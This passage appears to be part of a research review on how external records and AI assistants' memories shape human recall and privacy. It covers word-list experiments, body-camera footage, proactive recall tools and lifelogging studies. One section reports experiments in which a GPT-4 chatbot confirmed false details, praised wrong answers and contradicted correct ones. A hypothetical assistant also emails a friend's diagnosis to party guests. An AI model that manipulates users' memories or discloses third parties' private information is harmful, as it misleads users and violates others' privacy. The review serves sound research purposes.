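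In a third experiment, Pereira and colleagues told half of another 160 people that they would not have their list in the final round, and then gave it to them anyway. Of this group, 44% typed the extra word, compared with 66% of those who had expected the list. The people who had not expected it had presumably tried harder to learn the words, so they could check the list against a better memory. Getting the list back unexpectedly may also have made them suspicious.

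People who expect to have a record can also form false memories even when nobody has altered it. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, used lists such as "bed, rest, awake", whose words all suggest one that is missing ("sleep"). Participants wrote down all the words, expecting to have some lists during the test but not others. The researchers then withheld all the lists.

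In two experiments with 40 people each, participants again recalled fewer words from the lists they had expected to have. They also falsely recalled the missing word about three times as often for those lists (38% against 10%, and 35% against 13%). In a third experiment with 80 people, the rates were 40% and 21%.

Lu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the gist of a list from its exact wording. People pick up the gist without trying, but remembering the wording takes effort. Those who expect to have the list skip that effort, so they lack the detailed memory needed to rule out "sleep". They could still use the gist to reject an obviously misplaced entry. Someone who relies on an assistant to remember a dinner would probably object to a note that she had gone skiing that evening, but perhaps not to one that named the wrong friend as a guest.

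### Footage that missed part of the event

An accurate record can still mislead if it is incomplete. Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, tested this with 97 students who played police officers. The students watched a two-minute theft in a bar through a virtual-reality headset, while a simulated camera on their chests recorded a narrower view. They could look around freely, and their heads pointed an average of 38 degrees away from where the camera pointed.

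A week later, half the students wrote a statement about what they had seen. Then half of each group watched their own footage, while the rest watched part of a nature documentary. Finally, those who had written a statement could revise it, and the others wrote one for the first time.

Students who watched the footage reported an average of about 45 correct details and one wrong one, while those who watched the documentary reported 29 correct and three wrong. The 24 students who wrote a statement and then saw their footage added an average of 10.5 correct details and corrected or deleted about two errors.

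But these students also deleted an average of 2.3 true details, while those who had watched the documentary deleted almost none. Adams and colleagues report that the students had seen the deleted details but the camera had missed them. The number of deletions varied widely (standard deviation 5.1), so a few students probably deleted many details while most deleted few or none. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance.

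Writing a statement before watching the footage did not protect details from outside the camera's view. These made up about 4% of the correct details given by students who watched the footage, whether or not they had written a statement first, compared with 8% for students who didn't watch it. Part of that gap arises because the footage added so many on-camera details, so the deletions are better evidence of harm.

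Adams and colleagues call this "camera conformity". The footage may have changed what the students remembered, or they may have remembered the details and removed them to make their statements match it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody tested the students' memories again afterwards. In an earlier study that Adams and colleagues cite, writing a statement first did protect police officers from adopting their colleagues' errors. Writing first may be better at keeping false details out of an account than at preserving true ones.

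### Chatbots, summaries and edited pictures

Psychologists have long known that misleading questions can change what a witness remembers. Elizabeth Loftus, who did much of the classic work on this, has since worked with researchers at the MIT Media Lab on several experiments in which an AI system supplies the false information.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. One group answered in a written survey and another to a chatbot with a fixed script. The third group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to confirm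 the false details and elaborate on them. The last 50 people answered no questions at this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details that people accepted.

| After the video | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
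| Chatbot that confirmed false details | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot was not reliably more misleading than the survey, so there is little sign that answering a chatbot is harmful in itself. The confirmations seem to matter more, and added about ten percentage points to the error rate on the first day. A week later, the gap between people who used the confirming chatbot and people who answered no questions had shrunk from 26 points to 16. The group that answered no questions made more errors the second time, perhaps partly because the first test had asked them about the same false details.

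Chan and colleagues link their result to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Their chatbot did praise people for mistaken answers. But it also contradicted people who were right, which is closer to an assistant insisting on a mistaken memory than to flattery. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen one.

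Summaries can mislead people too. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 people on an article they had read. Misleading AI summaries increased false memories, and a chatbot that slipped in false details increased them more. The misleading systems also made people less confident about what they remembered correctly, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Chan and colleagues found no such effect. PsyPost notes that participants took the test immediately and had no personal stake in the article. People may be harder to mislead about their own lives.

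Pictures had effects of a similar size. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs, then a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same photographs, the same photographs with half of them edited by AI, or short AI-generated videos made from either set. The edits changed, for example, a person's expression, the time of day or the presence of soldiers. Participants then answered questions about the original photographs.

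On the 12 questions about edited details, people who had seen the originals twice gave an average of 2.3 wrong answers. Those who had seen edited pictures gave 3.8, and those who had seen videos of edited pictures gave 4.6. Videos made from unedited photographs had no reliable effect. Phones already offer AI tools that remove objects or combine several shots into one, so a person's own photo archive could contain such changes without anyone intending to deceive.

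In all these experiments, however, the researchers planted the errors. They made one question in five misleading or edited half the pictures, and two of the three studies used chatbots built to deceive. The results therefore show how often people accept a false detail they have seen. How often an ordinary assistant would mislead people also depends on how often models misremember their users. An accidental error in the same confident wording would probably be about as convincing, because the user sees the same sentence either way. Accidental errors should be rarer than planted ones, which reduces the total harm but also gives people less reason to be on their guard.

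### When a summary omits a condition

Suppose a woman and her assistant discuss an invitation for her to speak at a conference in May, and she decides to accept if the organisers pay for her travel. The assistant saves a short note that she will speak at the conference, but leaves out the condition. Three weeks later, she asks it what she decided. The incomplete note could harm her through a series of steps, and the experiments provide stronger evidence for some of these steps than for others.

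She may have made little effort to remember the condition, because she expected the assistant to keep it. The word-list experiments support this, and they suggest that she would remember the gist (a talk in May) better than the detail. But she set the condition herself, which should make it easier to remember than the words in those experiments, which somebody else had chosen for the participants.

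She may then read the note without noticing that anything is missing. Risko and colleagues showed that people overlook an added word, but they did not test a missing one. An omission is probably harder to spot because she has no unfamiliar entry to notice, though this is conjecture.

Even if she remembers the condition, she may drop it because the assistant's note doesn't mention it. Adams's students similarly deleted true details they had written down in the same session. The comparison is imperfect, because people know that a summary leaves things out but may think a video shows everything that happened.

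She may even come to remember having agreed unconditionally. The chatbot experiments make this plausible if the assistant tells her outright that she did. There is less evidence that people forget something because a record omits it. Adams and colleagues describe an experiment in which people cropped their own photographs and looked at the cropped versions several days later. Their memory was worse for the parts they had cut out and better for the parts they had kept. In another set of experiments, reviewing photographs sometimes slightly weakened memory for things not in them.

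In the last step, she accepts the invitation and pays for her own travel. None of these experiments measured a decision with consequences, so this too is conjecture. But an assistant that can send email could lead to the same result without changing her memory. If it drafts the acceptance from its own note and she approves the draft without thinking about travel, she has still given up the condition.

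### Do records do more good than harm?

Accurate records still correct far more errors than they cause. In Adams's experiment, the students who revised their statements after watching the footage made about 12.8 changes for the better and 2.8 for the worse. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, participants who had their lists recalled at least 95% of the words and produced the false word at most 8% of the time. When they knew they would have to rely on memory, they recalled 59–78% of the words and produced the false word 10–38% of the time.

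Even the lists that Risko and colleagues altered contained only about one false word in twenty, so anyone who relied on her own memory instead would have made more mistakes. The experiments therefore suggest that people need help telling which entries to doubt, not that they should distrust their records in general.

Of the safeguards tested here, a specific warning worked best without making people reject true entries. The notice from Pereira and colleagues named the exact word they had added. A vague label seems to do less. Everyone in *Synthetic Human Memories* saw the second set of pictures under the label "AI-enhanced image", and the edits still misled many. Because every group saw the label, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little. OpenAI's general warning that ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details is more like this label than Pereira's notice. An assistant would come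 closer to the notice if it told its user that last week it gave her the wrong date for an appointment.

People also caught more errors when they had expected to manage without their list. This safeguard takes a lot of effort, though, because people have to do the remembering that the record was supposed to save them.

None of these experiments gave people a link to an original source. Risko's participants had nothing to check the file against, so a link to the original conversation would have been an improvement. It would also let the woman in the example find her condition if she opened the link. But people check a record when they doubt it, and most of Risko's participants did not suspect that anything was wrong. The source can also contain mistakes, as REMORA's transcripts did.

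An assistant could also show a confidence rating for each memory. Pereira's results are encouraging, because people who had a reason for doubt mostly used it to reject the false word and not the true ones. The ratings would work only if wrong memories were rated lower than correct ones. They would do little about omissions, since a note that leaves out a condition contains no doubtful statement to flag.

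Keeping the user's own words next to the summary would probably help more with omissions. Adams and colleagues make a similar case for having police officers write a statement before they watch their footage. The first statement did not stop the students from deleting true details, but anyone who compared the two versions could see the deletions.

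## Field trials of systems that bring up the past unasked

An assistant that brings up the past unasked can cause trouble even when its record is accurate, because the system selects what its user is reminded of and when. Someone booking a flight, for example, may not want to be reminded of a dead parent.

The system also has less evidence of what its user wants than a search engine does. Rhodes and Maes (2000) point out that a doctor who searches a medical database has shown that she wants medical information, while one who opens the tourist board's site may want a golf course. Software that offers information unasked has to guess what a person needs from what she is doing, but it can help people who would never have thought to look.

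### The Remembrance Agent

Bradley Rhodes and Thad Starner built the desktop version of the Remembrance Agent at MIT in the mid-1990s. It ran inside a text editor that people also used for email. It compared what the user typed and read with her old emails and notes, and listed the best matches in three or four lines at the bottom of the screen (Rhodes and Starner 1996, *Remembrance Agent*).

The program matched documents by the words they shared with the user's text. One line might draw on her last 500 words and another on her last ten, so the list covered both her main subject and any digression. A later version gave more weight to words that were common in one document but rare in the whole archive. *The wearable remembrance agent* describes the wearable version, which showed the lines on a head-mounted display. For a minute after the wearer entered a new room, this version gave extra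 weight to notes connected with that place.

Rhodes and Starner knew that a relevant suggestion might not be useful. For someone reading an email about ballroom dancing, an announcement of a dance held six months ago is relevant but useless. They expected many useless suggestions, so they made them easy to ignore. The lines stayed in one place, had no colour and changed only every ten seconds or so. They kept showing lines even when the match was weak, because a line that appeared only for strong matches would have drawn the user's eye away from her work each time. Users could open the full document with one quick key combination, since even a delay of a second or two seemed to put people off.

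### Tests with essay writers and researchers

In his doctoral thesis, Rhodes reports an experiment in which 27 people from MIT had up to 45 minutes to write a page about student housing. All of them could search 16,240 articles from the student newspaper. Thirteen, chosen at random, also had the Remembrance Agent and a related program that annotated web pages. Rhodes left out two people in the search-only group who had opened unusually many articles. The rest of that group opened 2.8 articles on average, while the group with the agent opened 7.3, including 4.9 that the agent had suggested.

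Ten of the thirteen ranked the agent as their favourite tool. They rated it 1.5 out of 7 for distraction, against 2.6 for the search engine, but the difference was not significant and some people had misunderstood the question. One participant found the agent's suggestions less relevant than search results but said he "would never bother using the search engine". People in the experiments with dictaphones and notes also preferred a quick source to an accurate one.

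The extra reading did not noticeably improve the essays. Two graders, who did not know which tools each writer had used, found no reliable difference in the number of facts or the quality of the argument. The essays varied so much that a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The archive was also a newspaper's rather than a record of the writers' own lives, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it feels to have software bring up one's own past.

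In a second experiment, nine researchers rated 112 suggestions of published work related to papers they had written. The suggestions averaged 3.3 out of 5 for relevance and 2.7 for usefulness. Whenever a researcher rated a suggestion high for relevance but low for usefulness, they already knew the work, and about two-thirds of the time they had written it.

Rhodes then looked only at the 20% of suggestions that the software had scored highest. Their average relevance was 3.9, but their usefulness was still 2.7. The software's score somewhat predicted whether an item fitted the subject, but barely predicted whether the researcher wanted it. Seven of the researchers also rated suggestions from an archive of their laboratory's mailing lists, which is closer than published research to what an AI assistant stores. Usefulness fell to 1.7, and only 5% of the suggestions scored 4 or 5.

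### Six people's logs

Rhodes also analysed logs from six people who used the Remembrance Agent with their own archives for between three and seven months. On the 312 days when they had it running, it displayed 186,480 suggestions, counting repeats, or about 600 a day. They opened 197, or about two every three days. They rated only 49 of the documents they opened, with an average score of 3.1 out of 5.

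These six had chosen to keep the program for months, so most people would probably have found it less useful. But the logs don't record times when the line itself was enough, for instance because it showed how to spell a surname.

The 104 stories that Rhodes collected from 34 users give a better idea of what the agent was good for. It sometimes brought up useful emails that people would not have known to search for. One collaborator was finishing a proposal while a version of the agent kept suggesting the same old email. After ignoring it for some time, the collaborator opened it and found a similar proposal attached, which the new one badly needed to mention. Rhodes was about to put off someone who had asked for a dance club's schedule when the agent brought up the same person's first request, which had gone unanswered for two weeks.

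Stories like these can't show how often the agent helped, and people are more likely to remember a lucky hit than a useless suggestion. But the stories do show that unprompted recall can achieve something that better search can't. Users could tolerate nearly a thousand suggestions for each one they opened because ignoring a suggestion took at most a glance.

### Echo and the benefits of looking back

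Other systems bring up the past for its own sake. One is the Family Memory Radio, on which families listened to their old holiday recordings. Whittaker and colleagues watched the families use it and asked them ten open questions, but did not measure whether it made them happier. Pensieve, a 2010 system, emailed people their own old posts or questions about their past. Its designers studied how 91 users responded over five months. Their study shows what kinds of prompt people answer, but not whether they feel better afterwards.

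*Echoes from the past* (Isaacs, Konrad and colleagues, 2013) describes Echo, a phone app for recording everyday experiences and reflecting on them later. *Total recall*, a UC Santa Cruz article about Whittaker's research, describes a month-long trial of Echo's effect on well-being. Researchers randomly gave 33 people one of two versions of the app. Everyone wrote at least three private entries a day and rated their feelings about each event from 1 to 9. One group could not see their entries again after the day ended. The other group also received three old entries to read, comment on and rate again. Both groups completed well-being questionnaires before and after the month.

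Well-being improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. This weakens Echo as evidence that resurfacing memories makes people happier, since the first group improved without seeing an old entry. According to UC Santa Cruz, both groups also did better than people who reflected on emotionally neutral events. That comparison suggests writing about emotional events helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of writing from that of rereading.

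The trial was small enough to miss a real benefit. With 16 or 17 people using each version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about one standard deviation, which would be very large for an app. The results also don't rule out that a few people found the old entries upsetting while others gained from them.

Bad feelings about an event usually fade faster than good ones. The researchers wondered whether reading one's own raw account of a bad day would interfere with this, but apparently it did not. Whittaker goes further and argues that people need some bad memories to get the full benefit of looking back. When he asks people what an app should show, they tell him to "just keep it positive", but going back over a bad experience can help them notice what tends to upset them, or come to see it as something they got through.

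Later work from the same group looked at mood more closely. Konrad's *Does Mood Moderate the Relationship between Reflection and Well-being?* builds on earlier findings that reflecting on either good or bad memories improves well-being. It compares people's moods before and after they reflected on memories that either matched or clashed with how they felt at the time. *What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?* (Hollis, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) explores how records of past feelings could help people manage future ones. Whether mood changes the effect of reflection matters each time an assistant volunteers a memory, because it usually doesn't know what mood its user is in.

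Echo's users were also unusually well placed to benefit. Unlike someone who asks an assistant for a recipe, they had signed up to see their past entries again. They had also written those entries themselves, and the app gave them a place to write down what they now thought.

### Memories people did not want back

The best-known case of a painful memory resurfacing is from December 2014, when Facebook's Year in Review feature showed the web designer Eric Meyer a photograph he had posted of his young daughter, who had died that year. The feature surrounded the photograph with drawings of people at a party. The software probably selected it as a highlight because it had drawn many responses, but friends respond in large numbers to news of a death as well as to good news.

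In *Curatorial Agents*, Gulotta, Sciuto and colleagues asked 12 adults in Pittsburgh, aged 21 to 85, what they thought of systems that would choose and display parts of their past. The participants tried four mock-ups filled with invented data and imagined the data was theirs. One mock-up was an email inbox that brought back the messages from the end of a relationship.

Six of the twelve worried that such systems could harm their well-being or their relationships. One called the inbox insulting, because "I forget the things I want to forget on purpose". A woman on bad terms with her family did not want software to analyse her father's racism, which she already knew about. But nearly everyone thought a system might someday represent their experiences meaningfully, even if its version differed from their own, and seven saw value in passing records down through a family.

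These are predictions about how people would feel, which people often get wrong. Whittaker argues that they are wrong in this case, because they ask for happy memories when they could also benefit from sad ones. But nobody in Gulotta's study had received a real message from a former partner, so the study could have missed distress as easily as exaggerated it.

Choosing what to be reminded of seems to matter a good deal. Whittaker and colleagues asked 31 people to photograph their own mementos and arrange them in a program called MemoryLane, which displayed them in a drawing of a house, on maps and in a picture frame. People mostly picked things with happy associations, but some included places that reminded them of dead relatives and made them sad. They had chosen to keep these reminders and knew where in the program to find them.

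### The argument for forgetting

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argues more generally against permanent records in his 2009 book *Delete*. People change, and they forgive each other partly because the details of old wrongs fade. A record that preserves those details makes it harder to let go of a grievance, and can tie people to opinions and conduct they have abandoned. He proposes giving stored information an expiry date, so that forgetting is normal again.

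Whittaker and colleagues reject deletion as a solution because people are very unwilling to delete anything. The parents who kept thousands of near-duplicate photographs are evidence of this. Expiry dates would avoid the problem by deleting records automatically, but they would also remove records that someone later needs.

The Echo trial gives some reason to doubt that reminders of the past are harmful, since people who reread accounts of their worst days came to no measurable harm. But the trial lasted a month and measured how people felt about their own lives. It did not test whether they forgave anyone, or how a friend would feel about a five-year-old quarrel coming up again.

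Much of Mayer-Schönberger's concern applies more to an assistant that brings up the past unasked than to one that only stores it. Someone who keeps a letter about an old betrayal in a drawer can go years without thinking about the betrayal. An assistant could work the same way if it showed its records only on request. That would not protect anyone from a user who goes looking for old grievances, but the assistant would not prompt the search.

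### Software that detects what people have forgotten

The wearable assistant Memoro tries to volunteer memories only when its user has forgotten something, which would avoid many pointless interruptions. *Personalized Graph-Empowered Large Language Model for Proactive Information Access* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separately tests whether a system can detect that someone has forgotten something.

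One study uses pairs of stories in which people wrote about an experience and then wrote about it again later. Its system takes each event from the first story and checks whether the second contains anything related to it. One model judges this first, and a second component looks for supporting events, partly in a graph that links the people, actions and things in the story. If the two disagree, another model reassesses the event. Events missing from the second story count as forgotten, and the system is supposed to remind the user of them.

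The system identified 86% of the 1,897 events labelled forgotten. It also flagged about 380 events that the writer had mentioned again, so roughly one reminder in five would have been unnecessary. It was much worse at spotting contradictions, such as a trip that moved from July to "either April or June", catching one of only 24.

These figures measure how well the system predicts labels. Chang and colleagues did not show anyone reminders, so they could not measure whether reminders were well timed or helpful. The labels are also a problem, because people leave events out of a story when they are dull, private or painful, as well as when they have forgotten them. A man who describes a family holiday for the second time and omits the argument on the last night may remember it well. A system that predicted the labels more accurately would be more likely to remind him of it.

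### An old illness, quarrel or ambition

A woman who asks her assistant to plan a walking holiday might get a reply that mentions the cancer treatment she told it about two years ago. None of these trials compared an assistant that brings up such memories unasked with one that does so only when asked, so any prediction has to be based on the parts of the problem they did test.

Rhodes's experiments suggest that a link between a user's cancer and her holiday is weak evidence that she wants to hear about the cancer. Today's models understand text far better than a program that counted shared words, so they may make better suggestions. But the researchers in his second experiment rejected many suggestions because they already knew about them, and the user likewise already knows that she has had cancer.

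The Remembrance Agent's main safeguard was that users could overlook its suggestions, which appeared in a line at the bottom of the screen. That would not work here either, because the woman has to read the reply to get her holiday plan. Rhodes and Maes recommend revealing a suggestion in stages, so that people can lose interest before they have given it much attention. This works for dull suggestions, but the first few words of a painful one would upset her, and so would a polite question about whether she wants to discuss her treatment.

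If the illness affects how far she can walk, the assistant could plan shorter days without saying why. This spares her the reminder, but it hides an assumption that may be out of date, so she can't correct it. The assistant can avoid both problems by asking how far she would like to walk each day.

An assistant has less reason to bring up an old quarrel. If a user wants a birthday present for her sister, mentioning an argument they had in 2024 is unlikely to improve the choice and could revive a grievance both had dropped. The Echo trial suggests that she might benefit from thinking the quarrel over, but at a time she chooses.

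It is harder to predict whether a user will welcome a reminder of an old ambition. A forgotten plan to learn Italian resembles the unanswered email in Rhodes's story, and she may be delighted that the assistant mentions it when she books a trip to Rome, but if she has given up the plan, she may hear the reminder as a reproach. This would be less likely with a reminder she had set herself, because she would have chosen the subject and the time. Rhodes and Starner found that a document's age was often the best clue to whether it was still useful, so an assistant should at least be more hesitant to mention an ambition from three years ago than one from last week.

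The controls that assistants offer only partly cover these cases. By default, Claude leaves health out of its memory, which would prevent the remark about cancer but not the ones about the sister or the Italian lessons. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" applies to any subject, but a user is unlikely to think of using it until the assistant has already brought the subject up.

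## Field studies and surveys of privacy

People tell assistants about their friends' illnesses as well as their own. Users can at least look for a way to stop the assistant mentioning an illness, but their friends have no settings to change. Wearable cameras and microphones raised the same problem earlier because they record whoever is nearby, so researchers studied bystanders as well as wearers.

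### A diagnosis told over dinner

Suppose Tom tells his friend Anna that he has Parkinson's disease. Anna asks her assistant how she can support him, and it saves the diagnosis. In the spring she asks it to plan a party. It finds a restaurant without stairs and emails the guests that it chose the place because of Tom's illness.

Anna had agreed to the memory feature, and nobody broke into her account. The email still violates Tom's privacy under contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of camera glasses, explains that these norms cover what people may reveal and how far it may travel. They depend on the setting, people's roles and the terms on which they share information. Tom told a friend about his diagnosis at a private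 meal, so he could expect her not to announce it to a party.

The theory allows some uses of the diagnosis. If the assistant had picked a restaurant without stairs and given no reason, Tom would probably not have minded, since a considerate friend would do the same. Anna's original question is harder to judge. Most people would accept her asking her husband for advice, but the assistant, unlike her husband, sends what she says to a company's servers, and people have not settled what the norm for an assistant should be. Wang and colleagues say much the same about camera glasses. A theory based on existing norms is least useful for new technology, so it matters what people say they want when they encounter a recording device.

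### What wearers withheld and deleted

For *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras* (2014), Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues had 36 Indiana University students each wear a phone around the neck for a week. The phone took a picture every five minutes between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., and its bright red lanyard had a sticker saying so. The students could pause the camera or delete the last 15 to 60 minutes of pictures. Each evening they reviewed the day's pictures, deleted any they didn't want to keep, and marked those they would not be comfortable sharing with close friends and family, with other friends, with classmates and colleagues, or with everyone.

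The students were willing to share 92.4% of the 14,744 pictures analysed with all four groups, and withheld 3.8% from all of them. These figures probably overstate how relaxed they were about sharing, because nobody published the pictures and a picture counted as shared unless the student marked it. Many pictures were also too dark or blurry to show anything.

When Hoyle and colleagues asked students about a sample of the pictures, the most common reason for sharing one was having no good reason not to, and the most common reason for withholding one was having no good reason to share it. The students seem to have applied a default to the dull pictures that made up most of their day. Objects, often computer screens, were the next most common reason for withholding a picture (31%), followed by where it was taken (23%) and the people in it (18%). Students would share 87% of pictures that showed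 a screen and 95% of those that didn't.

Hoyle and colleagues conclude that lifeloggers care about bystanders. The students in their study said they did, and 61% agreed that a lifelogger needs bystanders' consent in private places. The students' decisions about sharing pictures are weaker evidence. They were as willing to share pictures with people in them as pictures without, and they gave someone else's privacy as a reason for withholding only ten of the sampled pictures. Some did, however, put the camera away for people who disliked it, and two got consent from everyone in their sorority house.

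### Pausing the camera or reviewing the pictures

Most students controlled the camera more by pausing it than by deleting pictures afterwards. They paused it about twice a day on average, mainly in bathrooms and in places that prohibited recording. Only seven students used the button that deleted the last few minutes. In the evening reviews, sixteen students deleted nothing, and one student made 214 of the 476 deletions. For most deletions, students gave no reason or said the picture was unusable. Fewer than forty deletions were because of what the picture showed.

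Hoyle and colleagues suggest that people pause the camera to avoid a tedious review later. That is plausible, but the university had told the students not to record in certain places, so some of the pauses show obedience rather than preference. The study also required participants to look through their pictures each evening. People using their own cameras would not have to, and the parents with thousands of unsorted family photographs suggest that few would.

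An assistant's user has fewer chances to control recording as it happens. She can decide what to type, but connecting her email is a single decision about years of messages, many of them written by other people. After that, she can only review what the assistant has stored and delete what she doesn't want, which most of Hoyle's students did less often than they paused the camera. She also has nothing like a phone on a red lanyard to remind her that the assistant is recording.

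### People who met a recording device

Hoyle's students reported almost no trouble from bystanders. Twenty-six of the 36 described positive interest, and 24 said nobody had asked them to stop recording, although one roommate avoided a student all week. But these are the wearers' impressions, and the bystanders had read a sticker about a university study that collected silent pictures.

An earlier study asked bystanders about a sound recorder. The recorder, described in *Personal Audio Loop* by Hayes, Patel and colleagues, is a phone program that always holds the last 15 minutes of sound, so that its owner can check a name or pick up an interrupted conversation. In *Prototyping and Sampling Experience to Evaluate Ubiquitous Computing Privacy*, Iachello, Truong and colleagues (2006) studied how the other people in those conversations would feel. Three researchers went about their normal lives,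 and after a conversation they handed the other person a card that described the program and asked them to imagine it had been running.

Forty-one people answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They thought it fairly important that the owner tell them about the recording and ask permission (3.8 for each), and more important that the owner ask before replaying the conversation to somebody else (4.3). But they were unlikely to ask the owner to erase the recording (2.3), and 43% would have let the owner keep it for as long as necessary. The designers had expected people to accept an hour at most. Iachello and colleagues conclude that people worried more about misuse of a recording than about its storage.

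Whether a conversation took place in public made little difference to whether people wanted to be told about the recording. How confidential they felt the conversation had been mattered much more, and it strongly predicted whether they would want the recording erased (r = 0.70). The researchers also classed each topic as sensitive or not by the categories in data protection law, such as health, money and religion, but these classifications did not significantly match what people considered confidential. For example, a chat about a mutual friend's marriage may fall outside the legal categories but still be something a person would hate to have replayed.

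The researchers recorded nothing, so these are guesses about how people would react. More than half of the respondents worked in technology or research. One researcher also felt unable to hand out cards in some situations, such as a medical visit. Iachello and colleagues suspect people would ask for deletion even less often in real life, because asking is awkward. If so, the silence of the people around Hoyle's students doesn't show that they were happy to be in the pictures.

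People gave similar answers about SenseCam. For *Encountering SenseCam* (2009), Nguyen, Marcu and colleagues asked people in real situations in two North American and two European locations how they would feel about the camera recording them. Participants would tolerate being recorded for particular purposes. They wanted the wearer to tell them about the recording, get their consent and ask again before sharing anything, but they were unlikely to demand deletion.

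People may tolerate a recording device more readily if they approve of its purpose. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) points out that earlier research had presented a wearable camera mainly as an aid for people with poor memory or sight. In the 2014 study, a researcher sat in cafés wearing mock camera glasses with no such explanation, while a colleague interviewed 31 customers. Sixteen were indifferent to the idea of being near the device, twelve were negative and one was positive.

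Those who objected said that glasses record more subtly and easily than a phone, which somebody has to hold up. One student expressed the uncertainty as "Are you recording my conversation?" Those who were indifferent often said that phones and security cameras already filmed them everywhere. Eleven of the 31 people interviewed had not particularly noticed the glasses, even though the researchers favoured people who seemed to have seen them. The interviewers didn't approach anyone deep in conversation, so they probably missed some of the people a recording could harm most. Some customers objected partly because such glasses were rare, but they are less rare now that Ray-Ban Meta glasses have sold more than two million pairs.

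### Place, purpose and the person recording

Wang and colleagues surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in China. They described scenes in public, semi-public and private or sensitive places, with strangers or acquaintances. Bystanders wanted more say over consent and sharing than wearers were willing to give. The gap widened in sensitive settings, where 65–90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. The setting and the relationship between the people mattered most to what respondents found acceptable.

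Place therefore mattered a lot in this survey but very little in the sound recorder study. The situations respondents considered may explain much of the difference. Iachello's respondents had just had an ordinary conversation, while some of Wang's imagined a camera in a sensitive place. A camera also records things people never chose to communicate, such as how they look undressed, and these depend heavily on where they are. A sound recorder mostly records speech, so the harm depends more on who later hears the recording.

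None of these studies varied place, purpose and the recorder's identity together, so they can't rank the three. But an assistant's information about bystanders mostly comes from words in chats and emails, so its memory is closer to the sound recorder than to the camera. How the information is later used is therefore a better guide to people's objections than where it was first shared. For example, Tom willingly told Anna about his illness and would object only to the email.

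### The Looki L1 and its commenters

The Looki L1, which went on sale in August 2025, combines a lifelogging camera with an AI assistant. It records short clips when it detects a change in what its wearer is doing. A model turns the clips into a daily summary and an archive that the wearer can query in ordinary language. For *Black Mirror?*, Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) collected 5,053 comments about the device (2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese) from TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network.

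Many commenters in both languages thought of dystopian fiction. "1984 wasn't supposed to be a product roadmap", one wrote. Others doubted that filming strangers in public was legal, or said they had given up on privacy years ago. A substantial group hoped the device would help people with dementia, memory loss or attention disorders. Mrs B's improvement with SenseCam gives that hope some support, though she reviewed pictures rather than AI summaries.

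English-language commenters also imagined using the device as evidence in private arguments. They called it "bad news for gaslighters", people who manipulate others by denying what happened, and one looked forward to "the amount of arguments I could win". Chinese-language commenters wrote more about employers and the state, and called the device "a gift to capitalists". Ma and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to culture, but the two groups also used different platforms and saw different reviews.

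A recording could serve as evidence for someone whose partner lies about what was said, but the lying partner could also wear a recorder and choose which clips to produce. Replaying a conversation to others was also the use for which Iachello's respondents most wanted the owner to ask permission first. An AI summary is weaker evidence than a recording because it can leave out the remark that started the quarrel. In the body-camera experiment, people dropped true details from their own accounts after watching footage that hadn't captured those details.

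Most of these commenters had probably watched a review rather than worn the device, so their comments show what people expect of such a product but little about living with one. Ma and colleagues used software to sort the comments into themes, then read samples. They don't say how many comments fell under each theme, so readers can't tell whether fear or hope was more common. People who comment on social media also have reason to favor jokes over balanced views.

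### What users believe an assistant keeps

A chatbot's memory is easier to misunderstand than Looki, which commenters could see was a camera. The interviews showed that some chatbot users think the memory ends with the chat.

People's beliefs about whether an assistant will remember a chat should affect what they disclose. Someone who might freely describe her sister's divorce in a chat she expects to disappear may leave out her sister's name, or not ask at all, if she knows the assistant will remember. Holding back also has a downside, because people who censor themselves get worse advice.

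The students in Hoyle's study were significantly less comfortable with a service that shared pictures automatically than with one where they chose each picture. If that preference extends to text, people may dislike assistants saving things without being asked, even if they don't object to any particular memory. But this finding concerns only the user's comfort, not that of the people the user talks about. If a user tells an assistant about a sister's divorce, the sister may not know the conversation took place, so she may have no chance to object.

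### Allen's warnings and O'Hara's reply

In *Challenges and Opportunities of Lifelog Technologies*, Jacquemard, Novitzky and colleagues reviewed 52 works on the ethics of lifelogging, half of which raised privacy. Several of the arguments come from the legal philosopher Anita Allen, who worried that people who record themselves do the work of surveillance for others, since the state can demand records that would not otherwise exist. A breach or the sale of a company can also expose those records. Allen also feared that lifeloggers would become "recreational spies" on the people around them, without the professional ethics expected of a detective.

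She also worried that lifelogging might stop being voluntary. If most people kept a lifelog, not having one could look like an attempt to hide something. Like Mayer-Schönberger, she thought people need some distance from their old mistakes. A woman who slaps a friend at a party may earn forgiveness, but she will find it harder to move on if a dozen guests have a recording of it.

Kieron O'Hara, a philosopher who has written about lifelogging with computer scientists, shares the worry about social pressure but thinks critics exaggerate the threat to privacy. He argues that security cameras and other people's phones already record us, so a lifelog adds little. Denning's indifferent café customers reasoned the same way. He also argues that a fuller record is fairer to the woman at the party because, unlike a single photograph, it shows the slap among years of friendship.

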